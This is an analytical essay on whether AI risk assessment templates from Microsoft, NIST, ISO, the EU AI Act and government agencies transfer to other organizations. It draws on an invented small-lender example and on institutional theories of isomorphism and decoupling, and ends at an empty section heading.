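# Whether Borrowed AI Risk Assessment Templates Transfer Across Organizations

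## What an AI risk assessment template is and what transfer means

An AI risk assessment is a written examination of how an AI system may harm people and what the people in charge of it will do about that. Many organizations use a template, a ready-made form or question list that a team fills in for each system. Technology companies, regulators, standards bodies and software suppliers all write templates, and some publish them for anyone to use. An issuer is the organization that wrote a template, and an adopter is an organization that uses it.

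Much of the harm an AI system can do depends on where people use it, who uses it and on whom. A face-matching tool with a fixed error rate is much more dangerous in a police investigation than at an office door. Such risks are context-specific, because nobody can identify them by examining the model alone. Borrowing a template is convenient, but an adopter needs to know whether one that worked for its issuer will also help identify the context-specific risks in the new setting, or will only produce paperwork that looks like everyone else's.

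### The parts of a template

Most templates have the same basic structure. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reduces the typical report to three parts: the intended use, the risks and the measures against them. Longer forms add a system description, a list of affected people, scales for likelihood and severity, and a sign-off.

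The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly that June, shows these parts in practice. An impact assessment is a written study of how a system may harm people and what its makers will do about it, ideally completed before the system is used. A team first records system information: authors, reviewers, release dates, a plain-language description of the system, and the regions and languages in which it will run. The team then lists the intended uses and fills in a new copy of the second section for each one.

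In the second section, the core of the form, the team gives evidence that the system suits its purpose, then completes a table of stakeholders, potential benefits and potential harms. The companion *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (Microsoft, 2022) provides prompts for finding stakeholders, including indirect ones who never use the system, such as bystanders and relatives. Microsoft acknowledges that it took the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders from Value Sensitive Design, a design method from Batya Friedman and David Hendry, so the template is itself partly borrowed.

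A worked example in the guide illustrates how much local knowledge a good answer takes. An imaginary team has built a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team lists emergency and scheduled patients as separate stakeholders because staff are under more stress in emergencies and the model predicts less accurately for patients who arrive without a medical history.

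The third section, on adverse impact, covers limitations, predictable failures (including false positives and false negatives), misuse, and three "Sensitive Use" triggers. One trigger is an effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit. A Microsoft team whose system meets a trigger must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. After a short section on data, the team lists all the harms in one table, matches each with a goal from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and notes first ideas for mitigation. Reviewers then sign the assessment. At a minimum, Microsoft says the PM, the manager responsible for the product, should verify that it is complete.

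Microsoft's form has no scale for likelihood or severity, although risk in the usual sense involves both. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Microsoft's tick-boxes rate other things, such as the complexity of the task and the role of humans. The template by Bogucka and colleagues includes likelihood and severity, each marked high, medium or low. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-by-three matrix, which places a risk in one of nine cells according to its probability and impact.

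The other gap is that Microsoft's form has no question about how a person can challenge a decision. Reviewers can miss this. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks and counted Microsoft's among the five that include contestability, the principle that people can contest what an AI system decides. Lee and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later pooled questions from seven sources, including Microsoft's. Only four of the 245 questions dealt with contestability, and all four came from two of the sources. The text of Microsoft's form supports the later count.

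### Templates, frameworks and standards

Practitioners use the word "template" loosely. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, applies it to ISO/IEC 42001, which is a different kind of document from a risk assessment template. An organization that adopts one may have taken on very little of the other.

A framework sets out functions and desired outcomes and leaves the user to write the questions. The NIST framework is voluntary, applies to any sector, and arranges the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the level of risk an organization should be ready to bear, so two lenders could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

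A management standard sets requirements for how an organization runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization handles its AI systems, and organizations can be certified against it, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. The standard requires an organization to determine its own circumstances and its role, such as provider or customer of AI, but it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". A certificate is therefore evidence that an organization has a working management system, but not that anyone answered a particular question about a particular tool.

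Guidance on impact assessment comes closest to a template. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers when to assess, who should be responsible, what to record and how to set thresholds and impact scales. An annex contains an example template. Several headings in the guidance (intended uses, geographical area and languages, complexity of the deployment environment) closely match headings on Microsoft's form, which suggests but does not prove a common origin.

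In the terms of Xia and colleagues, the NIST framework is descriptive and Microsoft's template is procedural, as were 13 of the 16 they studied. An organization that adopts a descriptive framework has to work out what to ask, while a procedural form supplies questions that reflect the issuer's choices. Microsoft's form is also part of a larger procedure, the company's Responsible AI Standard, which requires Microsoft teams to complete the form early in development and take it to designated reviewers. An outside organization that downloads the form does not get those reviewers or the Office of Responsible AI.

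### Four stages of transfer

Whether a template "transfers" is really four questions, and they can have four different answers.

- Adoption: the organization takes up the form, for example by naming it in a policy.
- Completion: staff fill it in with the organization's own facts.
- Detection: the work brings out context-specific risks.
- Effect: a decision changes, such as a purchase, a setting or a rule about who reviews refusals.

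Adopting a template is easy, since a manager can attach a form to a policy in an afternoon, but adoption is little evidence that anyone will fill in the form honestly. Staff can copy the issuer's sample answers into every box, so that the form looks complete but describes another organization. Even accurate local answers may not reveal a risk if the form doesn't ask about it. For example, a team can describe its whole system accurately on Microsoft's form and never consider appeals.

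Whether identifying a risk has any effect depends more on power and timing than on the template. Recording a risk changes nothing if the contract is already signed, and neither does reporting it to someone who cannot stop the project. At sign-off, Microsoft requires at least a check that the assessment is complete. A separate office at Microsoft can act on sensitive cases, but an organization that borrows the template has to provide its own equivalent.

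The later stages also do not always depend on the earlier ones. People sometimes discover a risk in a meeting about a form they never finish, and a decision may change because a regulator called. Evidence about one stage is therefore weak evidence about the others. A survey that counts organizations with a template measures adoption, and a comparison of finished documents for copied wording provides evidence about completion. Neither can show whether anyone found a risk they would otherwise have missed.

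### An invented example: a small lender

In this invented example, a lender with two loan officers serves one farming district and receives 500 applications a year. A software vendor whose other customers are national banks sells it a tool that recommends whether to approve or refuse each loan. The vendor includes its own risk assessment, already filled in with those banks in mind. The lender changes the name at the top of the form and files it.

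| Question on the form | Vendor's answer | At the lender | Does the answer carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model, and what data did the vendor train it on? | A scoring model trained on bank loan records | The same model | Yes |
| How secure is it? | Encrypted storage, yearly outside tests | The same storage, but both officers share one password | Mostly |
| Who is refused? | Applicants with missed payments | Also seasonal workers, whose income stops every winter | No |
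| Who can appeal, and to whom? | Any applicant, to the bank's complaints department | Any applicant, to the officer who refused the loan | No |
| Who may switch the tool off? | The bank's risk committee | Nobody in particular | No |

The answers about the product transfer well as long as the lender runs the same version, but they can still mislead about the consequences. The vendor describes the training data accurately, but the data contain few seasonal workers. Microsoft makes the same point with a hospital model trained on data from the United Kingdom. The description is accurate everywhere, but a team that wants to use the model in another country should retrain it on data from hospitals there.

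The answers about people and authority do not transfer at all, because the vendor could not have known about the farm workers or the missing committee. NIST warns more generally that an organization deploying a ready-made model may not recognize that its particular use carries risks the developer did not see. Microsoft, itself an issuer, likewise proposed in comments on the second draft of the NIST framework that developers and deployers should each map a system's impacts and test it.

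A copied scale does damage that is harder to see. Suppose the vendor's form grades severity by the number of wrong decisions a year: under 100 is low, 100 to 1,000 is medium, and more than 1,000 is high. With an error rate of 1%, a bank that handles 500,000 applications a year makes 5,000 wrong decisions and is graded high. The lender handles 500, makes 5 wrong decisions, and is graded low. Yet each of those five people loses a loan just as a bank's customer does, and loses more if no other lender works in the district.

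Grading by error rate instead of the number of errors would not fix this, because both organizations would score 1% and receive the same grade, although one of them wrongs a thousand times as many people. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. If 50 of the lender's 500 applicants are seasonal workers and four of the five errors affect them, their error rate is 8%, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else.

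The small lender can hardly check the vendor's figure, either. With 500 decisions a year and a true error rate of 1%, the number of errors would vary by chance between about one and ten a year. If the true rate were 2%, the lender would still see ten or fewer errors in more than half of years. A bank with 500,000 decisions a year would notice the difference at once if it could identify the errors, but wrongly refused applicants seldom get the chance to prove that they would have repaid.

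In terms of the four stages, the lender has adopted the form but not completed it, even though every box is filled. If the loan officers replaced the vendor's answers with their own, they might well identify the seasonal workers when answering the question about refusals. Whether anything then changed would depend on the owner and on what the contract allows the lender to adjust.

### What people expect of a common form

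There is a good case for borrowing a template, because writing a thorough question list takes a long time. Microsoft describes its form as the product of a multi-year effort, and Lee and colleagues began with 382 questions from five sources and worked on their list from 2022 to 2024. A lender with two loan officers will not repeat that work. A common form also sets a minimum, so a hurried team cannot skip the subject of misuse, and it lets a regulator or buyer compare systems.

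Ready-made questions can also detect risks specific to a project. Lee and colleagues tried their questions on eight AI projects in an Australian national research organization. The leader of a drug discovery project had not considered the risks in agreements with universities over the ownership of chemical formulas until the interviewers raised the subject. But Lee and colleagues chose three to five questions per ethical principle to suit each project and ran the interviews themselves, which is much more help than an organization gets when it downloads a template. Participants also complained that the list was too long and that some questions did not apply at their stage of work.

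The case against a common form starts with the issuer's assumptions. Microsoft wrote its form for teams that build software. Its fairness goal on quality of service applies where a difference between demographic groups "can be remedied by building the system differently". The lender cannot rebuild the vendor's tool, so on a literal reading it could write "N/A" beside a harm that it causes every winter. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before the release but kept the goals and triggers, and the last page says that users bear the risk of using the document. Microsoft's newer *RAI Assessment Template* warns that the assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system.

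Xia and colleagues found that most of their 16 frameworks nominally suit any sector but come with little clear guidance on how to adapt them to a particular organization, sector or region. They based this on reading the documents and did not watch anyone use them. The favourable evidence on adaptability also comes from opinions formed by reading. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts rated the template of Bogucka and colleagues as highly adaptable to other uses after reading one completed report about a meeting assistant. The plain three-part form used for comparison also scored well.

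Much of the disagreement is about which parts of a template the adopter borrows. An open question, such as who might be refused, can be as useful in a farming district as in a national bank, as long as somebody local answers it. A sample answer, a severity threshold or a list of responsible offices is much more likely to be wrong for the new organization. Customization, which means changing a template's questions, scales or procedure to fit the adopter, can correct this, but it gives up some of the saved effort and comparability that made the common form attractive. Organizational theorists have reasons to doubt that adopters will usually customize. They use the term isomorphism for organizations growing alike and decoupling for policies that diverge from practice.

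## Published templates, laws and software: how the forms spread

Organizations have many templates to copy or customize. In a 2023 review, Stahl and colleagues counted 38 AI impact assessment methods introduced by 2021, before Microsoft released its form.

The number of organizations using each form is much harder to find out. Anyone can download a free document without telling the issuer, so the firmest numbers come from pilots that enrol participants and laws that bind a defined group. Even a complete count would measure only adoption. Evidence about the later stages has to come from completed assessments, which few organizations publish.

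### A company publishes its own form

Microsoft said it released its template in 2022 to share what it had learned, invite feedback and contribute to a discussion about norms. It did not promise that the template would suit other organizations.

*Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* is Microsoft's impact assessment form, filled in during 2024 by Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, for a chatbot that answers questions about government services. Microsoft was a partner in the project, so the agency was working directly with the company that wrote the form. Whāriki, a Māori business network, contributed use cases.

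The staff filled in much of the form with local facts. They named the agency's head of AI and its senior lawyer as reviewers. They recorded that the chatbot performs worse in languages with less data, and they listed indigenous New Zealanders among the groups that existing bias in government websites might affect. Where the form refers to the Microsoft Privacy Standard, they answered about the agency's own privacy policy.

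Other parts stayed as Microsoft wrote them. The Sensitive Use triggers still include Microsoft's name, although the office that handles such reports is part of Microsoft. In the answer about fairness to people who do not speak English, the list of supported languages is still the placeholder "[INSERT]".

Some answers are complete but doubtful. The staff marked the goal of telling people that they are dealing with an AI system as not applicable, partly because the chatbot would have no audio, video or image outputs, but earlier in the document they listed real-time speech as a planned feature and a digital avatar as a possibility. They also wrote that the system neither allocates resources nor advises on their allocation, yet one suggested opening question was what benefits a business owner is entitled to. A wrong answer from the chatbot could lead someone not to apply. Microsoft's goal covers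 only outputs that "directly affect" allocation, so the staff could leave this risk out without misreading the form.

This is one case, and the agency withheld the table of stakeholders and harms from the released document, saying it contained free and frank opinions. The public version is good evidence that the agency adopted the template and filled it in unevenly. The team may have discussed the benefits problem in the withheld table, and outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment changed the chatbot.

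### Standards, and laws that reward them

NIST and ISO cannot require anyone to use their documents, but legislators can give companies a reason to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. The original version of Colorado's AI act, passed in 2024, included a similar defence for companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations, but the legislature postponed the act in 2025.

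These provisions reward the use of a framework, but a company that wants the protection will probably look for something more concrete to show a court, such as a form arranged under NIST's headings. Microsoft designed its newer assessment template to evaluate projects against both its own standard and the NIST framework, and Bogucka and colleagues based theirs on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A legal reward for following NIST can therefore lead companies to adopt questions that another organization wrote. The reward also gives a company more reason to keep good records than to look for risks that would embarrass it, although the Texas protection does at least depend on finding a violation.

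### Governments that require a form

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. According to AI Council Toolkit's *Impact Assessments*, an online guide with no named author, the form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines what the department must do next. Departments therefore adopt the form's thresholds as well as its questions.

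Australia uses a lighter form. Under a policy updated on 1 December 2025, federal agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing every AI use within the policy's scope. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* is a Word form with twelve sections. Every team starts with the first four, which include ratings of inherent risk. If every rating is low, an approving officer can end the assessment there. If any rating is medium or high, the team goes on to the other eight sections.

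Those early ratings matter because a team that misses a context-specific risk in section 3 may never reach the more detailed questions about harms and affected people. The agency provides some protection by requiring an assessing officer and an approving officer for each assessment, so the form includes part of its review procedure. Teams with novel or complex uses must also consider impacts that the form does not cover, and the agency asks them to report gaps.

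Before the requirement, 21 agencies volunteered to pilot an earlier draft from September to November 2024, a solid figure for voluntary adoption. Once the requirement applies, adoption should approach 100% of the uses that agencies identify as in scope, and it will be almost no evidence of whether the form suits the agencies.

### The European Union's compulsory questionnaire

The EU AI Act goes further, because it reaches private companies. Article 27 of the Act, headed *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, as opposed to the providers that develop and sell it. It binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for certain insurance decisions. Before first use, a deployer must describe:

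- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups likely to be affected "in the specific context"
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The duty on deployers was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It did so because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendments took effect.

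The Act also requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to write a questionnaire for these assessments. In November 2026 the Commission opened a draft to public comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft follows the order of Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Once the Commission adopts the final version, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

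The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. If too many apply, the AI Office will choose a balance of sectors, sizes and member states. The trial could provide unusually direct evidence on transfer, since many different organizations will use the same form. But volunteers probably take the subject more seriously than the average deployer, so the results may overstate how well the form works.

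Deployers can borrow answers even when the questionnaire is compulsory. Article 27 lets a deployer rely "in similar cases" on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out, and it does not define "similar". If the small lender in the invented example were in the EU, the duty would cover it, because its tool scores credit. The lender could argue that its loans resemble those of the vendor's national banks and rely on the vendor's assessment, which would again leave out the seasonal workers. A strict regulator would reply that the lender must still name the groups affected in its own district. How authorities interpret "similar" could matter more for detecting such omissions than the wording of the questionnaire. The Commission's draft explanatory notice covers how the provider's and deployer's duties relate, so it may narrow the lender's argument.

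Outsiders will see only part of the completed assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), explains that public authorities must publish a summary of each assessment in an EU database, while banks and insurers need not. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database. Regulators will hold the completed forms for private lending, so researchers will have trouble comparing them.

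Civil society groups had objected to the design well before the delay. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticizes the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, welcomed the idea of a template but asked for meaningful public consultation while the AI Office wrote it. The open comment period partly meets this request. It is separate from consultation with the people a particular system affects, which, as ECNL points out, the Act encourages but does not require.

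The Omnibus keeps the compulsory questionnaire for rights assessments but removes the Commission's power to impose a uniform template on providers' plans for monitoring a system after sale. The stated reason is that providers need flexibility to fit these plans to their own organizations. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The same argument would apply to deployers' rights assessments, but those may be treated differently because regulators expect to read many of them side by side, which is easier when they all have the same layout.

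### Forms inside software, and forms that public bodies share

Compliance software provides templates to organizations that never looked for one. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing a company's internal processes, includes seven questionnaires with its AI governance products, among them a general impact assessment and one for fundamental rights. According to ServiceNow's *Assessment templates reference*, each starts as a draft that an administrator must publish before anyone can use it.

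The general impact assessment comes with no rules connecting answers to risks or controls, so the customer also has to write them. Without them, a worrying answer triggers nothing automatically. ServiceNow says customers remain responsible for their own compliance.

The software also has built-in assumptions about procedure. ServiceNow advises customers to start the rights assessment after a conformity assessment has identified possible implications for fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, conformity assessment is the provider's job, and whether Article 27 requires a rights assessment depends on who the deployer is and what the system is for. A bank that waited for a conformity assessment to identify such implications could miss a duty it had from the start.

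The AI Office cannot settle its questionnaire before comments close in January 2027. ServiceNow aims to update its software for major new rules within 12 to 18 months of publication, so even a 12-month update would arrive after 2 December 2027. Updates that change only the content generally come sooner, and a new list of questions may count as one. Customers who adopt the supplier's rights form now will probably still have to replace it.

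American public agencies also share forms through the GovAI Coalition, which the City of San José, California, started in 2023. The coalition circulates model policies and a standard fact sheet that AI vendors fill in. The fact sheet can describe the product but cannot cover how an agency will use it.

The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, combines the data protection impact assessment required by EU law with a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has since released free desktop software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official guidance, offers another method, for researchers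 with EU funding. European deployers can therefore choose among several forms until the AI Office's version becomes compulsory.

### How the issuer shapes the questions

These forms share the basic structure of most templates, and they differ mainly in what a user can skip.

| Form | Written mainly for | How users rate risk | Complaints and appeals | Role of affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
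| Microsoft, 2022 template | Teams that build software | No scale for likelihood or severity | No question | Staff list them as stakeholders |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | The article sets no scale | Deployer describes how people can complain | Consultation encouraged, not required |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Australian federal teams | Low, medium or high; all low can end the assessment | Guidance covers rights of review | Team identifies and consults stakeholders |
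| ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights | Public authorities | Severity and likelihood | Public summary explains how to raise concerns | Consultation in every phase |

Each issuer's position explains much of this. Microsoft can redesign its products, so its form steers teams towards design changes. Australian agencies make decisions that people can challenge in court, and the guidance tells them to have someone ready to answer questions there. ECNL campaigns for the people affected by AI systems, and it expects a strong assessment to consider less intrusive options, including not using AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, wrote its 2022 form for teams seeking access to a planned NHS collection of medical images and included a workshop with patients. Organizations that choose a form for convenience also take on its issuer's position, often without noticing.

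The origin of a question can be hard to trace because issuers also borrow from each other. Some credit their sources. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* acknowledges an extensive contribution to its questionnaire from AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, and from Michele Loi. The AI Council Toolkit cites Microsoft and Canada as precedents for its own template. An organization that takes its form from a site like that may be using ideas at third hand, with no link to the guidance that explained them. This borrowing also makes adopters harder to count, since a company can use most of Microsoft's questions without knowing where they came from.

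### The case for one shared framework

If every issuer leaves something out, one response is to agree on a common base. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue that international human rights law already provides one. Its list of rights is broad, and courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting it, so a team that works through the list is less likely to overlook a whole category of harm. For company procedure, they recommend the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. They fault both the EU AI Act and NIST's framework for not referring to either.

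A shared vocabulary would also help buyers and sellers understand each other, since a hospital or a lender is more likely to know general standards of business conduct than the specialist language of AI governance. Companies that operate in many countries would face fewer rules that differ only slightly.

Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on scope (how many people are affected), scale (how grave the harm is) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). These criteria would fix the copied severity scale in the lender example. The five wrongful refusals a year affect few people, but they are grave and hard to put right, so the lender could no longer record the risk as low just because the number is small. Someone would still have to know about the farm workers and the missing competitor, because no framework can supply that knowledge.

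The proposal rests on professional experience. Allison-Hope and colleagues kept the points they found themselves repeating when they gave advice, which they call a repetition test. They did not compare organizations that use rights-based frameworks with others. Four of the five worked at Google at some stage of the project, and a company of that size has an interest in uniform rules. That does not make the argument wrong, and the human rights institutions that welcomed the EU template have no such interest, but nobody in this group has shown that a rights-based form brings out more context-specific risks than Microsoft's does.

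They also do not want everything to be uniform. They advise against treating an assessment as a timeless truth, want a process that can end in a decision not to launch, and accept that the right mitigation may vary a great deal by location or context. A common list of rights would prompt the lender to ask who loses access to credit, but the owner would still have to decide whether appeals should go to someone other than the officer who refused the loan.

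## Organizational theory: why firms copy and what copying should produce

Ideally, a lender would choose the risk assessment template most likely to show whom its loan tool harms. But sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organizations often adopt procedures because others expect them to. If so, a borrowed template can serve its adopter well without revealing any risks specific to its context.

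### Formal structure and legitimacy

An organization's formal structure consists of its official departments, job titles, policies and programmes. Earlier theorists assumed that such structures spread because they coordinate work well. But researchers repeatedly found that staff in real organizations broke the rules and that managers did not carry out their own decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, sought to explain why formal structures spread even where nobody follows them.

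Their answer is legitimacy, the general acceptance that an organization is acting properly. Laws, professional training and public opinion support shared ideas about what structures a responsible organization should have. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas rationalized myths. Such a myth may be true, but people accept it without checking its results. An organization with the expected structures can more easily get loans, donations and official support, and one that lacks these structures can be accused of negligence.

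Two of their examples describe purposes that a signed AI risk assessment can also serve. A company puts up No Smoking signs partly because the signs protect it from charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. A firm also pays for economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and, if the plan fails, let managers show that they acted prudently.

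Legitimacy matters most where results are hard to judge. A school's results are harder to inspect than a car, so parents and governments look at certified teachers and approved courses instead. Risk assessment is also hard to judge, because it succeeds when harm does not happen. The small lender in the invented example cannot even measure its tool's error rate reliably. Customers and regulators who cannot see the results will look at the form of the assessment.

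Powerful organizations also try to shape what others expect. Meyer and Rowan give the example of car makers, who try to influence the public's idea of a good car and the legal standard for a safe one, so that rivals have to meet both. A large vendor whose assessment form becomes the standard gains a similar advantage, whatever its reasons for publishing it.

### Why the form and the work drift apart

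General rules often fit particular cases badly. A compulsory curriculum may not suit some pupils, and a standard treatment may not suit some patients. A shared risk assessment template has a similar problem with context-specific risks.

According to Meyer and Rowan, an organization in this position could refuse the rule, follow it rigidly, admit that the rule does not work or promise reform, but each choice would lose it support or disrupt its work. It can avoid these problems by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure while the work goes on separately. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Accreditors and public agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

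*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of this research, describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail. Managers expected near chaos, but trains ran and supervisors worked almost as before because the reform hardly affected daily operations.

Committed staff often solve problems informally, so decoupling is not necessarily cynical. At the small lender, an officer might phone seasonal workers and correct the tool's refusals by hand while the filed form still describes a national bank's customers. A reader of the form would conclude that the lender had missed the risk. Whether a document was copied or carefully prepared is therefore weak evidence of how good an organization's practice is. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

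### Three pressures to be alike

The best-known version of the argument is *The iron cage revisited*, published in 1983 and reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell (2000). They argue that the main pressure on organizations now comes from the state and the professions instead of market competition. Paradoxically, they argue, managers who act rationally to change their own organizations make organizations more alike. They call this process isomorphism and divide it into three kinds.

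Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over the organization. One example is the EU's questionnaire for deployers, which is compulsory from December 2027. Customers can coerce too, as when a buyer accepts only suppliers with an ISO certificate or a city requires AI vendors to fill in the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to imitate others that seem successful. A hospital that has never assessed an AI system may copy Microsoft's assessment form because the company is large and presumably competent.

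Normative pressure comes from professional training and networks. For example, the network of Catalan data protection officers published a joint template that each member can bring to a different employer.

The pressures can act together. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants at WNET, a public television station in New York, after the Reagan administration cut its government funding. The station had to avoid upsetting critics in Washington and did not know how to survive. The consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and the station came to resemble other broadcasters. A consultant who sells the same AI risk form to ten clients similarly pushes them toward the same practices.

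Each pressure should transfer a different part of a template. A regulator can get firms to adopt a template, and to complete it if somebody checks. Imitators can copy only what they can see, which in Microsoft's case means the form without the reviewers behind it. Professional training can teach people how to answer the questions as well as which questions to ask. Trained staff may also resist empty compliance. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a case study by Turco in which employees refused to go along with decoupling that strayed too far from their professional role. A template that arrives with trained people should therefore get further through the four stages than one that is simply downloaded, although DiMaggio and Powell were writing about organizational structure in general and did not test this.

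In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the article, Powell (2023) limits the theory to organizations that face only weak selection by performance and belong to a well-structured field. The first condition probably holds for AI risk assessment, because few companies lose business over a sparse table of harms. The second holds for national banks, which share regulators, consultants and trade associations, but it is doubtful for a lender with two loan officers in a farming district.

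Powell also adds two mechanisms to those in the original article. One is proselytizing, which means championing and broadcasting a practice, as Microsoft did by releasing its template. The other is convening, which means bringing organizations together to set an agenda, as the GovAI Coalition does.

### Spread and resemblance are different things

Researchers often confuse isomorphism with diffusion, the spread of a practice from one organization to another. DiMaggio and Powell presented diffusion as a route to isomorphism, but according to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, many later researchers treated isomorphism as the cause of diffusion. Saying that firms adopted a template "because of isomorphism" therefore explains the adoption by one of its possible results. The causes are the three pressures. A template can also spread widely without making its adopters much alike.

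Studies of whether organizations become more alike have had mixed results. In one that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, British public organizations largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. In another, American colleges' programmes did not become more alike as the field matured, because the colleges were competing for students. A meta-analysis, however, found that all three pressures make organizations more similar. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that researchers have measured similarity in too many different ways for anyone to say how well the evidence supports the theory.

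Organizations that use the same template can have the same questions, the same answers or the same pattern of decisions. The 21 Australian agencies that piloted one government form had the same questions by design, which is harmless. It would be worrying if they had also given identical answers about different groups of people.

Firms can also come to resemble each other only within separate groups. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe radio stations that imitated others in the same local market, which produced similarity within markets rather than across the industry. Customers of one compliance software supplier could likewise resemble each other but differ from another supplier's customers.

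### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan describe a gap between the policies an organization adopts and what its staff do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out the policy but it does not achieve its purpose. They argue that means-ends decoupling is now more common and does more damage, as outsiders increasingly press organizations to do what their policies promise.

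The small lender shows how one can replace the other. When it filed the vendor's form unread, it had a policy but did not follow it. Suppose a regulator objects, and the two officers fill in the form again, carefully, using their own figures but the vendor's severity scale. That scale still rates five wrongful refusals a year as low, so the lender does nothing more. The officers have now followed the policy in full, but the seasonal workers are no better off.

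Inspection can close the gap between policy and practice, but it may widen the gap between means and ends. When nobody can tell whether a procedure works, organizations tend to monitor the procedure itself. Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and resources to move away from the organization's main goals. A company that answered every AI incident by adding questions to its form could experience all three.

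Many of these gaps are unintended. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A subsidiary that receives head office's AI form with no explanation could fill it in badly without anyone meaning to deceive.

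### The theory applied to responsible AI

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, used these ideas to review earlier research on why organizations struggle to implement responsible AI, a general term for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Horneber concludes that both kinds of decoupling can explain the failures, since some organizations adopt policies but do not carry them out, while others carry them out without achieving what they intended.

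Horneber traces the problem partly to institutional pressures, some driving responsible AI and others holding it back, and partly to the people who build the systems. Some practitioners act as institutional entrepreneurs, who work to change existing practices, while others act as custodians, who maintain them. Two companies could therefore get different results from the same template because only one employs somebody willing to argue for it.

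*Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found that responsible AI practice was scattered and examined why firms' announcements remain decoupled from their operations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) examined decoupling inside technology companies, using 25 interviews with ethics workers and observation of industry workshops.

This fit supports the theory only modestly, because the two kinds of decoupling together cover almost any failure. Either the staff did not carry out the policy, or they did and it did not work. Knowing how often each occurs would be more informative. Organizations can also decouple from a form they wrote themselves, so evidence of decoupling does not show that borrowing caused it. To show that, researchers would have to compare borrowed forms with home-made ones.

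### Convergence through shared language models

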